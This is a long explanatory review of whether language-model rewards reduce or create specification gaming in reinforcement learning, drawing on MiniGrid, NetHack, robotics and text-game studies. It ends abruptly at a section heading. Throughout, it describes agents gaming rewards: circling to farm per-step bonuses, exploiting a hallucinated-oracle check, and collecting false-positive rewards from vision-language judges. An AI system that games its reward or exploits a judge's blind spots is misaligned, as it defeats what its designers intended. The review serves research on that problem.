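# Whether language-model priors reduce or create specification gaming in reinforcement learning

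## Specification gaming, and how a language model comes to supply a reward

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective without achieving what its designer intended. It is a common problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. People have mostly specified the reward by hand, with a formula or a few lines of code that tend to leave something out. More recently, researchers have begun to give part of this job to language models, because these models have learned a good deal from human text about what people mean when they ask for a door to be opened or a block to be stacked. Researchers disagree about whether this makes rewards harder to game or gives the learning program new mistakes to exploit.

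The program that learns is the agent. At each step it observes a state (the situation it is in), takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total of the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually counting for less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give the standard definition, here with the steps numbered from the present:

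G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 discounted fifty times adds about 0.6 to the return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The designer's wishes enter the formula only through the rewards, so an optimal policy can be useless.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from DeepMind, describes a well-known example in which designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face when the agent was not touching the block. Stacking the blocks is fairly hard, but turning the red one over is easy and also leaves its bottom face high off the floor, so the agent turned it over and collected the reward.

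Krakovna and her co-authors attribute specification gaming to a flawed specification, since the learning algorithm did what it was designed to do. They add that a better algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss, so a small error in the reward can matter more as algorithms improve. They also count auxiliary rewards, which designers add to help an agent learn, as part of the specification. An agent that games an auxiliary reward is therefore gaming the specification, whether a person or a model wrote that reward.

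The *intended objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not any reward expresses it. In the Lego case, it was a stack of two blocks. The height of a block's face was a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for that objective. Many authors call specification gaming "reward hacking", and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the two terms as synonymous or closely related.

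### DoorKey, and why designers add rewards

MiniGrid is a collection of small grid worlds for testing reinforcement-learning methods. One of its tasks, DoorKey, is simple enough to follow by hand. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes the 8×8 version, in which a wall splits the grid into two rooms. The agent starts in the same room as a key. To succeed, it must pick up the key, unlock a door in the wall, and reach a goal square in the other room. The positions of the wall, door, key, goal and agent change with each episode (one complete attempt), so memorising a route doesn't help.

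The official documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, gives the reward as

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed)

for success and 0 for failure. An agent that reaches the goal after half its allowance of steps gets 0.55. It gets nothing for the key and nothing for the door. A reward like this one, which comes with the environment or which the designer writes before any language model is involved, is the *task reward*. As proxies go it is a good one. The goal square lies behind a locked door, so in the ordinary course of the game an agent cannot collect the reward without doing the rest of the job.

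The task is hard to learn because the reward is sparse. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and a random sequence of turns, steps and grabs rarely includes the key, then the door, then the goal. Until one does, every episode scores 0 and the agent has no reward to learn from. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents for 3,000 episodes on the task reward alone, using a standard algorithm and ten random seeds, and measured success over the last hundred episodes of each run. The agents succeeded 99.8% of the time on a 5×5 grid, but only 2.3% of the time on the 8×8 grid. Adding rewards that people had designed and tuned for the task raised success on the 8×8 grid to 100%.

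Designers add intermediate rewards, a practice known as reward shaping, so that an agent can learn from episodes in which it doesn't reach the goal. The DoorKey variant in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) gives 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal, along with small rewards for moving closer to whichever of these comes next. The agent therefore learns something from an episode in which it only finds the key.

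But each added reward changes what the agent is optimising, and the best policy for the new total may not be the best policy for the task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball. It might learn to step away and touch the ball again repeatedly, without ever trying to win. Krakovna and her co-authors report a real case from the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track, but the agent ended up repeatedly circling through the same few blocks.

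### How a language model comes in

Shaping the reward in DoorKey requires knowing that keys open doors, which the agent does not know. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) starts from a nearly identical case, in which an agent that must open a locked door finds a key for the first time and does not know that it is useful. A person would know at once, and a language model trained on human text also has this knowledge. The model's stock of such knowledge and expectations is called the *language-model prior*. Researchers have found several ways to turn the prior into numbers that an agent can train on. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts them by whether the model provides the reward values itself or writes a program that computes them.

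**Scoring outcomes.** The most direct method is to ask the model whether the agent did what the user wanted. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3 with a description of the task, the user's objective (as a description or a few examples), an account of the episode, and a question asking whether the outcome met the objective. They converted the answer into a 1 or a 0 and used that as the reward. One task was to train a negotiator to be "versatile", a quality that is easy to recognise in examples but hard to write as a formula. On DoorKey, the model would read an account of the episode and answer whether the agent had used the key and reached the goal. That single answer at the end would be about as sparse as the task reward, so this method does little to help exploration unless the model also scores partial progress. A language model that scores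 behaviour or text in this way, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric, is called an *LLM judge*.

**Stating preferences.** Klissarov and colleagues instead asked a model to compare. They worked with NetHack, a dungeon game that displays short messages about events, and showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, which answered that it preferred the first, the second or neither. They then trained a separate, smaller network to give each message a number r that fits the answers, under the rule

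P(a preferred to b) = eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ ÷ (eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᵇ⁾)

If one message scores one point higher than another, the rule gives about a 73% chance that the language model would choose it. The agent trains on the small network's scores, alone or in a weighted sum with the task reward, and the researchers do not query the language model again. On DoorKey, the language model would presumably choose "you pick up the key" over "you bump into the wall". In NetHack, "The door opens." was among the messages with the highest learned reward.

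A language model can also write the reward as a program. Wang, Tang and colleagues gave a model a description of each task and had it write a Python function. At every step, the function receives the agent's observation and action, the task reward, and facts such as the agent's position and what it is carrying, and returns a new reward. The function can also store information within an episode, so on DoorKey it could add 0.2 the first time the agent holds the key and nothing after that. One advantage is that a person can read the code before training starts. Eureka, an earlier system, searches over hundreds of such programs.

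**Matching images to a description.** When a task provides pictures and no convenient text, a vision-language model, trained on images and text together, can judge how well an image fits a sentence. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses CLIP, which turns an image and a sentence into two vectors, or lists of numbers. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is higher when they point in similar directions. For DoorKey, the system would compare a picture of the grid at each step with a sentence such as "the agent is standing on the green square". This requires no reward code or collected examples.

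**Supplying a potential function.** A potential function Φ(s) assigns each state a number for how promising it looks. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model rate the agent's progress in a state between 0 and 1, and multiply the rating by a constant to get the potential. The agent never receives this number directly. At each step from a state s to a state s′ it receives the task reward plus

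γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

which is roughly the change in how promising things look. Suppose the potential is 0.2 before the agent has the key and 0.5 afterwards. With γ at 0.99, picking up the key earns 0.295, and standing about with the key afterwards costs 0.005 a step. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) draws the potential from a vision-language model instead. Adding rewards of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged under certain conditions, which is the reason for the roundabout arithmetic.

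All five produce a *language-model reward*. The first four can replace the task reward or be added to it. The fifth, a potential function, makes sense only as an addition, because another reward has to define the task.

### Three questions that get run together

Asking whether language models reduce specification gaming conflates at least three questions, and the same method can do well on one and badly on another.

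One question is whether the language-model reward repairs a flaw in the task reward. The Lego reward was flawed because an agent could earn it by turning the block over. If the designers had asked a vision-language model whether the red block was sitting on the blue one, and the model had correctly answered no, turning the block over would have earned no reward, and the flaw would have been repaired. DoorKey has almost no such flaw to repair, because its task reward already roughly matches the intended goal. A language-model reward that raises success on DoorKey has made the task easier to learn, which is useful but only weak evidence about gaming. Much of the published work reports success on tasks of this kind, and those results are easy to overinterpret.

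Another question is whether the language-model reward adds a new flaw. Wang, Tang and colleagues found a clear case on the 8×8 grid. One of their generated reward functions gave 0.02 for every step forward. Before discounting, fifty such steps add up to more than the maximum task reward for reaching the goal, and walking is much easier than finding a key. The agent learned to walk in circles, which the original reward had not encouraged, and solved the task about 5% of the time.

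The last question is whether the language-model reward makes the agent better at exploiting a flaw already in the task reward. This is easy to miss because the language-model reward can look sensible when examined alone. In one NetHack task, Klissarov and colleagues rewarded the agent for finding a character called the oracle, but the environment's check for success also accepted a hallucinated oracle. The agent trained on the task reward alone never found this loophole, while the agent trained on both rewards did. The faulty check belonged to the environment, so correcting an error in the language model's preferences would not have removed it, whereas rewriting one line of code would have fixed the agent that walked in circles.

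### The positions

Some researchers expect language-model rewards to be harder to game than hand-written ones. Kwon and colleagues point out that a model learns commonsense expectations about human behaviour from internet-scale text. On this view, those expectations let a reward cover parts of the intended objective that nobody wrote down.

Others expect agents to exploit the model's own mistakes. They see a language-model reward as one more proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that a reward from an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots, which the agent can then learn to exploit.

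A third group would use the language model only as a potential function, which leaves the task reward as the only definition of success. Hounwanou and colleagues argue that the model's errors can then slow learning but cannot change which policies are optimal.

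## The case that language models make rewards harder to game

The designers in the Lego example did not tell the agent that the red block had to rest on the blue one. People who stack blocks take this for granted. A language model probably would too, and the case for language-model rewards generalises from examples like this one. It runs as follows:

1. Designers leave out of a reward what they take for granted.
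2. Human text records much of what people take for granted.
3. A model trained on that text can apply what it has learned to new situations.
4. A reward from such a model therefore covers more of the intended objective, and leaves an agent less to exploit.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has made a related argument about human values in general. The conclusion does not strictly follow from the premises, because a reward can cover more of the objective and still contain errors of its own. It needs evidence from trained agents, and much of the early evidence comes from small experiments run between 2021 and 2024 with models that are now well out of date.

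### What rewards omit and what text records

The best measurement of what rewards leave out comes from text adventures, games in which the player types commands and reads what happens. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) examined 25 games that Infocom published in the 1980s. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling morally significant events with a severity from 1 to 3. Theft is a 2 and murder a 3. In expert walkthroughs of the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral, including killing a lizard in a gruesome way. Other immoral actions, such as blowing pepper in a butler's face, lose the agent no points.

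This shows that the rewards omit ordinary morality. It is weaker evidence about what the games' designers intended, since they may not have minded if a lizard died.

Two small checks offer evidence on whether language models learn from text what designers leave out of rewards. *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (Wang, 2024) asked 15 people to rate five events, such as breaking a vase or taking a shower in public, from −10 to 10. GPT-3.5's ratings fell within the range of human answers for every event except eating in public, where some people had pictured a restaurant and others a bus or train. Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-3 to define four ways of judging an outcome between two players. It correctly defined total welfare, equality and Pareto-optimality (nobody can do better without somebody doing worse), and its definition of Rawlsian fairness, which favours the worse-off player,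 was partly right.

### Applying that knowledge to new cases

Kwon and colleagues used matrix games to test whether GPT-3 could apply the definition of an objective. In these games, two players each choose an action and a table gives their payoffs. The researchers asked GPT-3 which outcomes met a stated objective, such as the greatest total payoff. Stating the objective improved its accuracy by 48% on average, compared with a prompt that left the objective out. When they shuffled the payoffs so that well-known games like the Prisoner's Dilemma no longer had their usual layout, the improvement shrank to 36%. They suspect that GPT-3 had seen the standard versions in training, so some of its success was probably recall, but most of the improvement remained after the payoffs were shuffled.

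Their negotiation task, which included the "versatile" style, was longer and less familiar. GPT-3 judged each style without a definition, using three labelled examples with short explanations. Agents trained on its judgments were 46% more accurate on average than agents trained on a conventional classifier that had learned from the same three examples. They were only 4% less accurate than agents trained on the true reward. The classifier needed hundreds more examples to label as well as GPT-3 did.

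In a pilot study, ten people chose their own styles and supplied the examples. They rated the resulting agents 3.72 out of 5 for matching the style, against 1.56 for agents trained towards the opposite style. The difference is large, but the opposite-style agents are a weak baseline.

The user still has to supply some information about the objective. In a simpler bargaining game, Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 a single example, with or without a sentence explaining it. Labelling accuracy was about 32% lower on average without the explanation. One example is compatible with many objectives, and the model's prior was not enough to identify the right one reliably.

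### Avoiding harms that the task reward ignores

If language-model rewards cover more of the intended objective, agents trained on them should avoid harms that the task reward doesn't mention. *LMPriors* (Choi, Cundy and colleagues, 2022) tested this on Island Navigation, a gridworld in which an agent has to reach a goal without entering the water. The task reward doesn't penalize entering the water.

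The environment supplies the agent's distance from the water as a number from 0 to 3. Choi and colleagues turned this into a phrase: in the water, close to it, neither close nor far, or far. Their prompt to GPT-3 began by explaining that it was about a navigation robot that was not waterproof, and went on to give some example judgments. It then asked whether being at the given distance was good, neutral or bad. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so the researchers could turn the answer into a graded score:

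added reward = P(good) − P(bad)

The scores were −1 in the water, −0.3 close to it, 0.6 at the middle distance and 0.95 far away. At every step, the agent received the score for its position plus the task reward.

The researchers trained agents for 100,000 steps with ten random seeds. Without the added reward, the agents entered the water 8278 ± 1079 times during training. With it, they entered 2917 ± 85 times, about 65% fewer. The language model made learning safer, which would matter a great deal for a real robot near water. But both groups found the optimal policy, so the experiment had no bad final policy for the language model to correct.

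The added reward was also not potential-based. Choi and colleagues gave the agent 0.95 for every step it stood far from the water. If they had used the same scores as potentials, with γ at 0.99, the agent would have lost 0.0095 a step by standing there. They mention that a designer may use the potential-based form to preserve the optimal policy, but they did not use it in this experiment. The optimal policy stayed the same, although their reward did not guarantee that it would.

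The prompt also weakens this result as evidence for the whole argument. A designer who thinks to write that the robot is not waterproof has already noticed the danger, and could have written a penalty for water in one line of code. GPT-3 worked out how bad each distance was, but it did not have to discover that water mattered.

#### Vases, people and showers

In Wang's gridworld, an agent had to collect a key and reach a door, and a vase stood on the shortest path. Wang prompted GPT-3.5 to answer as a "socially and morally aware person" and rate the event, without any hint about vases. The agent received the rating as an extra reward, and also became less likely to step onto a neighbouring square with a negative rating. After training, it hit the vase 0 times in 300 test episodes, while an agent trained on the task reward alone hit it 215 times. Here the added reward changed the final policy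 in the direction people would want. However, Wang wrote the description of the event by hand, so the experiment did not test whether the model could detect that a vase had broken.

Other versions of the same world show how sensible ratings can add up to a bad reward. In one, the agent could reach the door by killing one person or by breaking ten vases. GPT-3.5 rated killing a person at −10, the bottom of the scale, and breaking a vase at −3. Breaking ten vases totalled −30, so killing the person earned the higher reward. Wang fixed this by having the model compare whole paths and nudging the agent towards the one it chose. The model chose correctly, and the agent eventually stopped taking the path that killed the person.

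In another version, the world contained a shower, a hamburger and a change of clothes. When the prompt described a public place, the agent avoided the shower and the clothes. When it described a private one, GPT-3.5 rated all three positively, because the prompt asked whether they were appropriate there. The agent then went to all three, although its task was only to reach the door.

Wang seems to have expected this kind of problem. The ratings could only range from -10 to 10, while reaching the goal earned a reward of 100. Wang also added a small penalty for each step, partly to stop the agent from exploiting items that the model rated highly.

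#### A conscience for text adventures

Hendrycks and colleagues tried a similar idea in a much richer setting. They trained RoBERTa-large, a fairly small language model, further on everyday moral judgments. Their agent chose among commands by Q-value, its estimate of the return each command would lead to. The resulting classifier read each command as a sentence beginning with "I". If it scored the command as immoral, the system subtracted 10 from the Q-value, which in effect banned the command.

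Hendrycks and colleagues measured immorality by adding up the severity of the agent's immoral actions in an episode. The average fell from 3.13 to 1.90, while game completion barely changed, from 3.68% to 3.64%. They describe the fall in immorality as 64% in their text, but the averages in their table give 39%.

This method leaves the reward alone and overrides the agent's choices. It therefore supports the claim that a model can apply moral knowledge to new cases, and says less about language-model rewards. For those, the relevant comparison is a variant in which the researchers subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the classifier flagged an action:

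| Method | Immorality | Game completion |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Ban on flagged actions | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty, with perfect labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban, with perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The penalty worked, though less well than the ban. Even with perfect labels, a penalty of this size left 40% of the original immorality in place. A model can therefore identify exactly what the designer omitted and still fail to prevent it if the reward it supplies is too small relative to the task reward.

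These agents also earned less than 4% of the points available, so they had little progress to lose. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of whether reducing harm lowers scores, because its agents scored more than twice as many points as a random player. They played ten text games from a later collection called MACHIAVELLI. Agents trained only for points committed 62% more ethical violations than the random player. Agents trained with a classifier that lowered the Q-values of harmful actions committed only 6% more than the random player, and they scored 27.7 points, compared with 29.7 for the agents trained only for points.

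Mujtaba and colleagues' own method adjusts an agent after training by mixing its choices with those of a set of classifiers. Raising the classifiers' share to an equal mixture brought violations down to about the random player's level, but cut points to 15.6. All of the classifiers are small, so the study, though recent, does not test the knowledge in the largest current models.

### Training on the model's judgment alone

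In Island Navigation and the text games, the task reward still defined the agent's goal. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained agents only on rewards from a vision-language model. The agents learned to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house, and to open apps on a simulated Android phone.

The model was a version of CLIP. The system compared the model's similarity score for the goal with its scores for other goals, and converted these into a probability that the agent had achieved the right one. If the probability passed a threshold, the agent received a reward of 1 and the episode ended. The researchers also recorded the true reward but didn't show it to the agent.

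As training raised the reward from the model, the true reward rose too. Larger models, from 200 million up to 1.4 billion parameters, recognised success in recorded episodes more accurately, and the agents trained on them earned more true reward. These results directly support the argument's conclusion, because the agents' only objective was to satisfy the model's judgment, and doing so mostly led to the intended result.

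The wording of the goal mattered, however. "Screenshot of [the app] on Android" worked better than "Open [the app]", although a person would treat them as the same request. Baumli and colleagues suspect the first phrase worked better because CLIP learned from image captions, which describe what is in a picture and rarely give instructions.

They report that they saw no reward hacking "within the training budget", but an agent might find a flaw with more training or a better algorithm. The researchers were also looking for a particular pattern, in which the true reward falls while the model's reward keeps rising. They did find a systematic gap between the two rewards, which they attributed to the model's inaccuracy, and an agent can keep collecting some undeserved rewards without its true performance ever falling. Each episode also ended at the first reward, so an agent that found a false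 positive could collect it only once per episode, unlike the boat in Coast Runners, which could circle back for more.

A more recent experiment shows that an agent can exploit this kind of reward within an ordinary training run. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a vision-language model's yes-or-no answer to whether a robot had completed a nut-assembly task as the only reward. The model often answered yes too early, and the agent learned to earn a high reward from these false positives without ever completing the task. The absence of gaming in Baumli and colleagues' experiments therefore seems specific to their models, tasks and training runs.

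### The same claims with newer models

Robotics is a harder test of whether better models give better rewards. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on videos of real robots attempting tasks. Each model scored the attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect), and people had checked the correct score for all 2,831 episodes. A model's error was the average distance between its scores and the correct ones.

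GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85, but the errors varied widely between groups of tasks. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one group and 1.37 on another, and Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 0.37 to 1.49. On a five-point scale, an error of more than a point could easily make a failed attempt look like a near success. The premise that models can apply their knowledge to new cases holds up well for some robots and camera angles, and badly for others.

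Lee and colleagues' results support Baumli and colleagues' finding about accuracy. They trained agents in simulation on reward models of varying quality and found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting agent's success. The finding about size needs more qualification, because GPT-5 mini, with an error of 0.69, was more accurate than GPT-5, and the most accurate model had only 8 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues made that model by training an existing one, Qwen3-VL, on about 45,000 scored robot episodes, which cut its error from 0.89 to 0.67.

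Much of that training used examples of failure. Most recorded robot episodes are successful demonstrations, so the researchers created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. When they left these examples out, a 4-billion-parameter version had an error of 1.45, worse than its 1.03 before any robot training. General knowledge gave these models a useful start, but they became good judges of robots by training on examples of robot failure.

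Lee and colleagues then used three sources of reward to train a real robot arm on two tasks, in settings that were new to the reward models. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Their 8-billion-parameter model | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

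Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, was nearly useless as a source of reward on the first task. The smaller model came much closer to matching a person, especially on the drawer. Each figure is based on 20 trials, so the gap between 80% and 90% is only two attempts, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Whether the environments are too simple

One fair objection is that gridworlds, old text adventures and short negotiations give an agent few ways to cheat. A good result is unsurprising if the only hazard is water and the prompt mentions that the robot isn't waterproof.

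The best reply is that the simple settings in these comparisons put the language model at a disadvantage. A designer can list everything that might go wrong in a gridworld and write a penalty for each item, but nobody can do that for a kitchen. Designers take more things for granted in more complex settings, so a language model that has already learned many of those things has a larger advantage as a judge. On this view, the model should be compared with the reward a person would actually write for a complicated task, including its flaws.

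Some evidence from harder settings supports the reply. The drawer and the toy monkey were physical objects, and rewards from a model that had never seen those settings raised success from 10% to 80% in one case and from 5% to 50% in the other. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) reports that a reward learned from a vision-language model's preferences outperformed rewards carefully designed by people. Klissarov and colleagues observed that agents trained on a language model's preferences played NetHack, a very complicated game, in a recognisably human-like way.

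I think the reply rebuts the claim that language models help only in toy worlds, but it is less convincing about gaming. In a complicated setting, a designer will forget more things, but a model will also misjudge more situations, and an agent will have more to try. Lee and colleagues trained their robot for 6,000 steps, starting from a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. This was enough to show that the reward pointed in the right direction, but it gave the robot little chance to find the model's mistakes.

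## The case that language models add new flaws to exploit

The case against language-model rewards is that the model's output is one more proxy for what the designer wanted. Even if a language model accurately represents what an open door is, the agent trains only on a number derived from the model's output, which may be a Python function, a yes or no, a score out of five, or a vector to compare with another vector. Wherever that output departs from what the designer wanted, the agent can earn reward without doing the task. Because training optimizes only for reward, it tends to find those places.

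Someone who makes this argument can accept nearly all of the case for language-model rewards, including the claim that models know what designers leave unsaid, and still expect errors when a model converts that knowledge into a numerical reward.

The modest version of the argument is that language-model rewards contain flaws that agents exploit, and the evidence for this is strong. The ambitious version is that they contain more flaws, or worse ones, than the rewards people would have written. Testing this requires a comparison with human-written rewards, and the results there are mixed.

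### Flaws in reward code

Reward code is the clearest evidence because anyone can read it. Wang, Tang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write rewards for nine MiniGrid tasks. The prompt described the task and briefly summarised the interface, and the model had one attempt at each function. The researchers then read the functions to see how they failed.

One common failure was reward flooding, in which the function keeps giving reward for something easy to repeat, which swamps the reward for finishing. The other was using the interface incorrectly. MiniGrid numbers its actions, so that 0 means "turn left" and 2 means "move forward". Some functions used the wrong numbers, and some relied on information that the environment doesn't document. A function that treated 0 as a step in some direction would reward an agent for turning on the spot.

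Less often, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent. This weak shaping wastes training time but gives the agent nothing to exploit, and the researchers found it hard to distinguish from a training run that had simply gone badly.

One reward function that the model wrote for the 8×8 DoorKey task gave the agent 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, and it kept a record so that the agent could collect each bonus only once. It also gave 0.01 for every step the agent spent holding the key. The model was evidently able to use the fact that keys open doors and to write a bonus that an agent can't farm, but it left the per-step bonus open to farming. In a trial run of 500 episodes, the agent solved the task 29% of the time.

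### Why walking in circles was the better policy

The arithmetic suggests that the agent earned more by walking in circles for 0.02 a step than it would have by finishing the task. This is a worse problem than getting distracted before it could learn the task.

Wang, Tang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that steps forward for ever at 0.02 a step has a return of

0.02 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2.0

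Now suppose the agent steps forward every time and reaches the goal on its fortieth step, and assume a goal reward of 1, which is slightly high. The forward steps contribute about 0.66, and the goal reward, discounted for the 39 steps before it, contributes about 0.68. The total is roughly 1.3.

Finishing sooner lowers the agent's total reward, because the episode ends at the goal and the rewards for walking stop. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps gets only about 1.2. An agent next to the goal can step onto it and collect 1, or turn around and collect up to 2.0 by walking. Even an agent that had mastered DoorKey would get more reward by staying away from the goal.

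The conclusion also holds for real episodes, which have a step limit. With about 70 steps left, walking is already worth as much as reaching the goal. An agent in a small room also has to turn, which earns nothing, but circling is still worth more than the goal if slightly more than half of the agent's moves are steps forward. On a walk around a three-by-three block, two-thirds of the moves are steps forward.

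The idea behind the function was reasonable, since an agent has to move around to find a key. A reward of 0.005 per step would have been worth at most 0.5, so reaching the goal would still have been the better choice. By the same calculation, the 0.01 per step for holding the key could be worth about 1.0, roughly as much as the goal. The safe amount depends on the discount factor and the size of the task reward, and common sense about keys and doors doesn't help determine either.

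### When the added reward did worse than none

A flawed reward can still help if the agent would otherwise learn nothing. The table gives average success rates over ten runs for six of the nine tasks. On the other three, agents rarely succeeded with any reward.

| Task | Task reward alone | With a one-attempt language-model reward | With a reward that people tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.9% |
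| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 17.7% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 29.2% |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 18.9% |

The language-model reward lowered success on exactly the three tasks where agents did best without it. A bad added reward can do more harm to an agent that is already learning from the task reward than to one that can't, because the latter has little success to lose.

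Success fell most on LavaGap, where the agent has to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. A lower success rate also doesn't by itself show gaming, since the extra reward may only have made the task harder to learn. The human-tuned reward left success on LavaGap almost unchanged, so adding a reward doesn't have to lower success this much.

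These results only partly support the ambitious version of the argument. People did much better than the model on the larger DoorKey task and on LavaGap, but slightly worse on FourRooms and KeyCorridor. They had also tuned their bonuses, while the model had a single attempt.

The variation between functions matters more to the argument than the averages do. For the 8×8 DoorKey task, Wang, Tang and colleagues trained agents on five of the model's functions, using five random seeds for each. The choice of function accounted for about 96% of the variation in success, though with so few functions the true figure could be as low as 66%. Every function came from the same model and the same kind of prompt, so the model's knowledge of keys and doors was the same throughout. The reward didn't reliably reflect that knowledge.

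### False positives from vision-language models

When a reward comes from comparing images with text, there is no line of reward code that a person can inspect for a flaw such as a bonus that never stops. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied such rewards in three games. They gave each agent a walkthrough of short instructions, such as climbing down a ladder or jumping to a rope. At each step, the system rewarded the agent according to the cosine similarity between its recent behaviour and the current instruction. They used CLIP, a vision-language model, and trained it further on examples from each game. CLIP is far behind current models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the experiments isolate the problem well.

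The researchers first tested whether the similarity score reflected what the agent had done. They took matching pairs of behaviour and instruction and altered them so that they no longer matched, by playing the frames backwards, adding "do not" to the instruction, swapping the order of two sub-tasks or cutting one out. The model still gave the altered pairs high scores. Its scores reflected what the scene and the sentence had in common, but largely failed to reflect whether the agent had done what the sentence asked.

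Agents then collected rewards they hadn't earned. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game, the agent has to grab a key and escape a room. The model rewarded the agent in many parts of the room, including when it fell off cliffs.

In a MiniGrid task that requires the agent to visit objects in a set order, agents trained on the task reward alone scored 24.9 on a measure that combines success across sub-tasks. Adding a vision-language reward reduced the score to 12.4 when the model was given a single frame and to 19.4 when it was given a stretch of behaviour. Scores also fell in Crafter, a survival game, but Huang and colleagues attribute part of that drop to the walkthrough, which had no advice for an agent under attack by zombies.

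#### Which kind of error does more harm

The vision-language model in the MiniGrid experiment also missed many real successes, so false positives alone can't explain the result. To separate the two errors, Huang and colleagues replaced the model with simulated ones that read the agent's position directly from the game. One simulated model gave no undeserved rewards but withheld a chosen percentage of the deserved ones. Another gave every deserved reward, plus a one-off reward of 0.1 at places covering a chosen percentage of the map. Agents did worse with false positives than with missed rewards.

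The comparison is uneven because a tenth of the map probably contains many more places than a tenth of the sub-goals, so the agent with false positives may have met many more errors. The result is still notable because the undeserved rewards did harm by pulling the agent off course, even though each was small and the agent could collect it only once.

Huang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to fear false positives more. Let V\*(s) be the best return an agent could get from state s, and let h(s) be the estimate of it that the added reward implies. Their analysis, which builds on earlier work, gives an upper limit on the part of the agent's shortfall that the added reward causes. The limit is the sum of two terms:

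- One adds up V\*(s) − h(s) over the states that an optimal agent would visit. It grows when the reward undervalues good states.
- The other adds up h(s) minus the best achievable value over the states that the learning agent actually visits. It grows when the reward overvalues those states. (Strictly, this is the best value in the altered problem that the agent trains on.)

If h is suitably conservative, the overvaluation term is never positive and drops out of the limit. If h overvalues a state, the agent has a reason to visit it, and visiting it more often makes the term larger. Undervaluing a state doesn't create this feedback, because the agent isn't drawn to that state.

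This explains why an agent's own learning can magnify false positives but not false negatives. False positives are not necessarily always more harmful, since undervaluing good states still raises the limit, and a model that never recognised success would be useless.

### Why most early rewards can be undeserved

Even an accurate judge can give mostly undeserved rewards when success is rare. Suppose a new agent succeeds in 0.1% of its episodes. A judge recognises 95% of successes and wrongly rewards 1% of failures. In 100,000 episodes, the numbers are:

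- 100 successes, of which the judge rewards 95
- 99,900 failures, of which the judge rewards 999

The agent receives 1,094 rewards but has earned only 95 of them, about 9%, so training at this stage mostly reinforces whatever behavior fools the judge.

If the agent improves anyway, the share of deserved rewards rises quickly. With the same judge, about 49% of the rewards are deserved once the agent succeeds 1% of the time, and about 91% once it succeeds 10% of the time. The danger is greatest at the start of training, which is also when designers most want a language model's help, since an agent that already succeeds often can learn from the task reward.

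The calculation also assumes that the false-positive rate stays at 1%. That figure is an average over the failures of an untrained agent, and training changes which failures occur. If the judge marks one kind of failure as a success most of the time, the agent will produce more of it and the rate will rise. The robot in the 2026 nut-assembly experiment seems to have learned this way.

Base rates may also help explain an odd result from Huang and colleagues. On their test examples from Crafter, about 98% of the rewards the model gave were correct, but agents trained with it still performed poorly. The researchers point out that agents in training reach situations unlike the test examples, and that false positives are common in those situations. Success is also likely to be much rarer early in an agent's training than in a test set that draws on expert play, so a larger share of the same model's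 rewards would be wrong.

### Judges that follow a rubric

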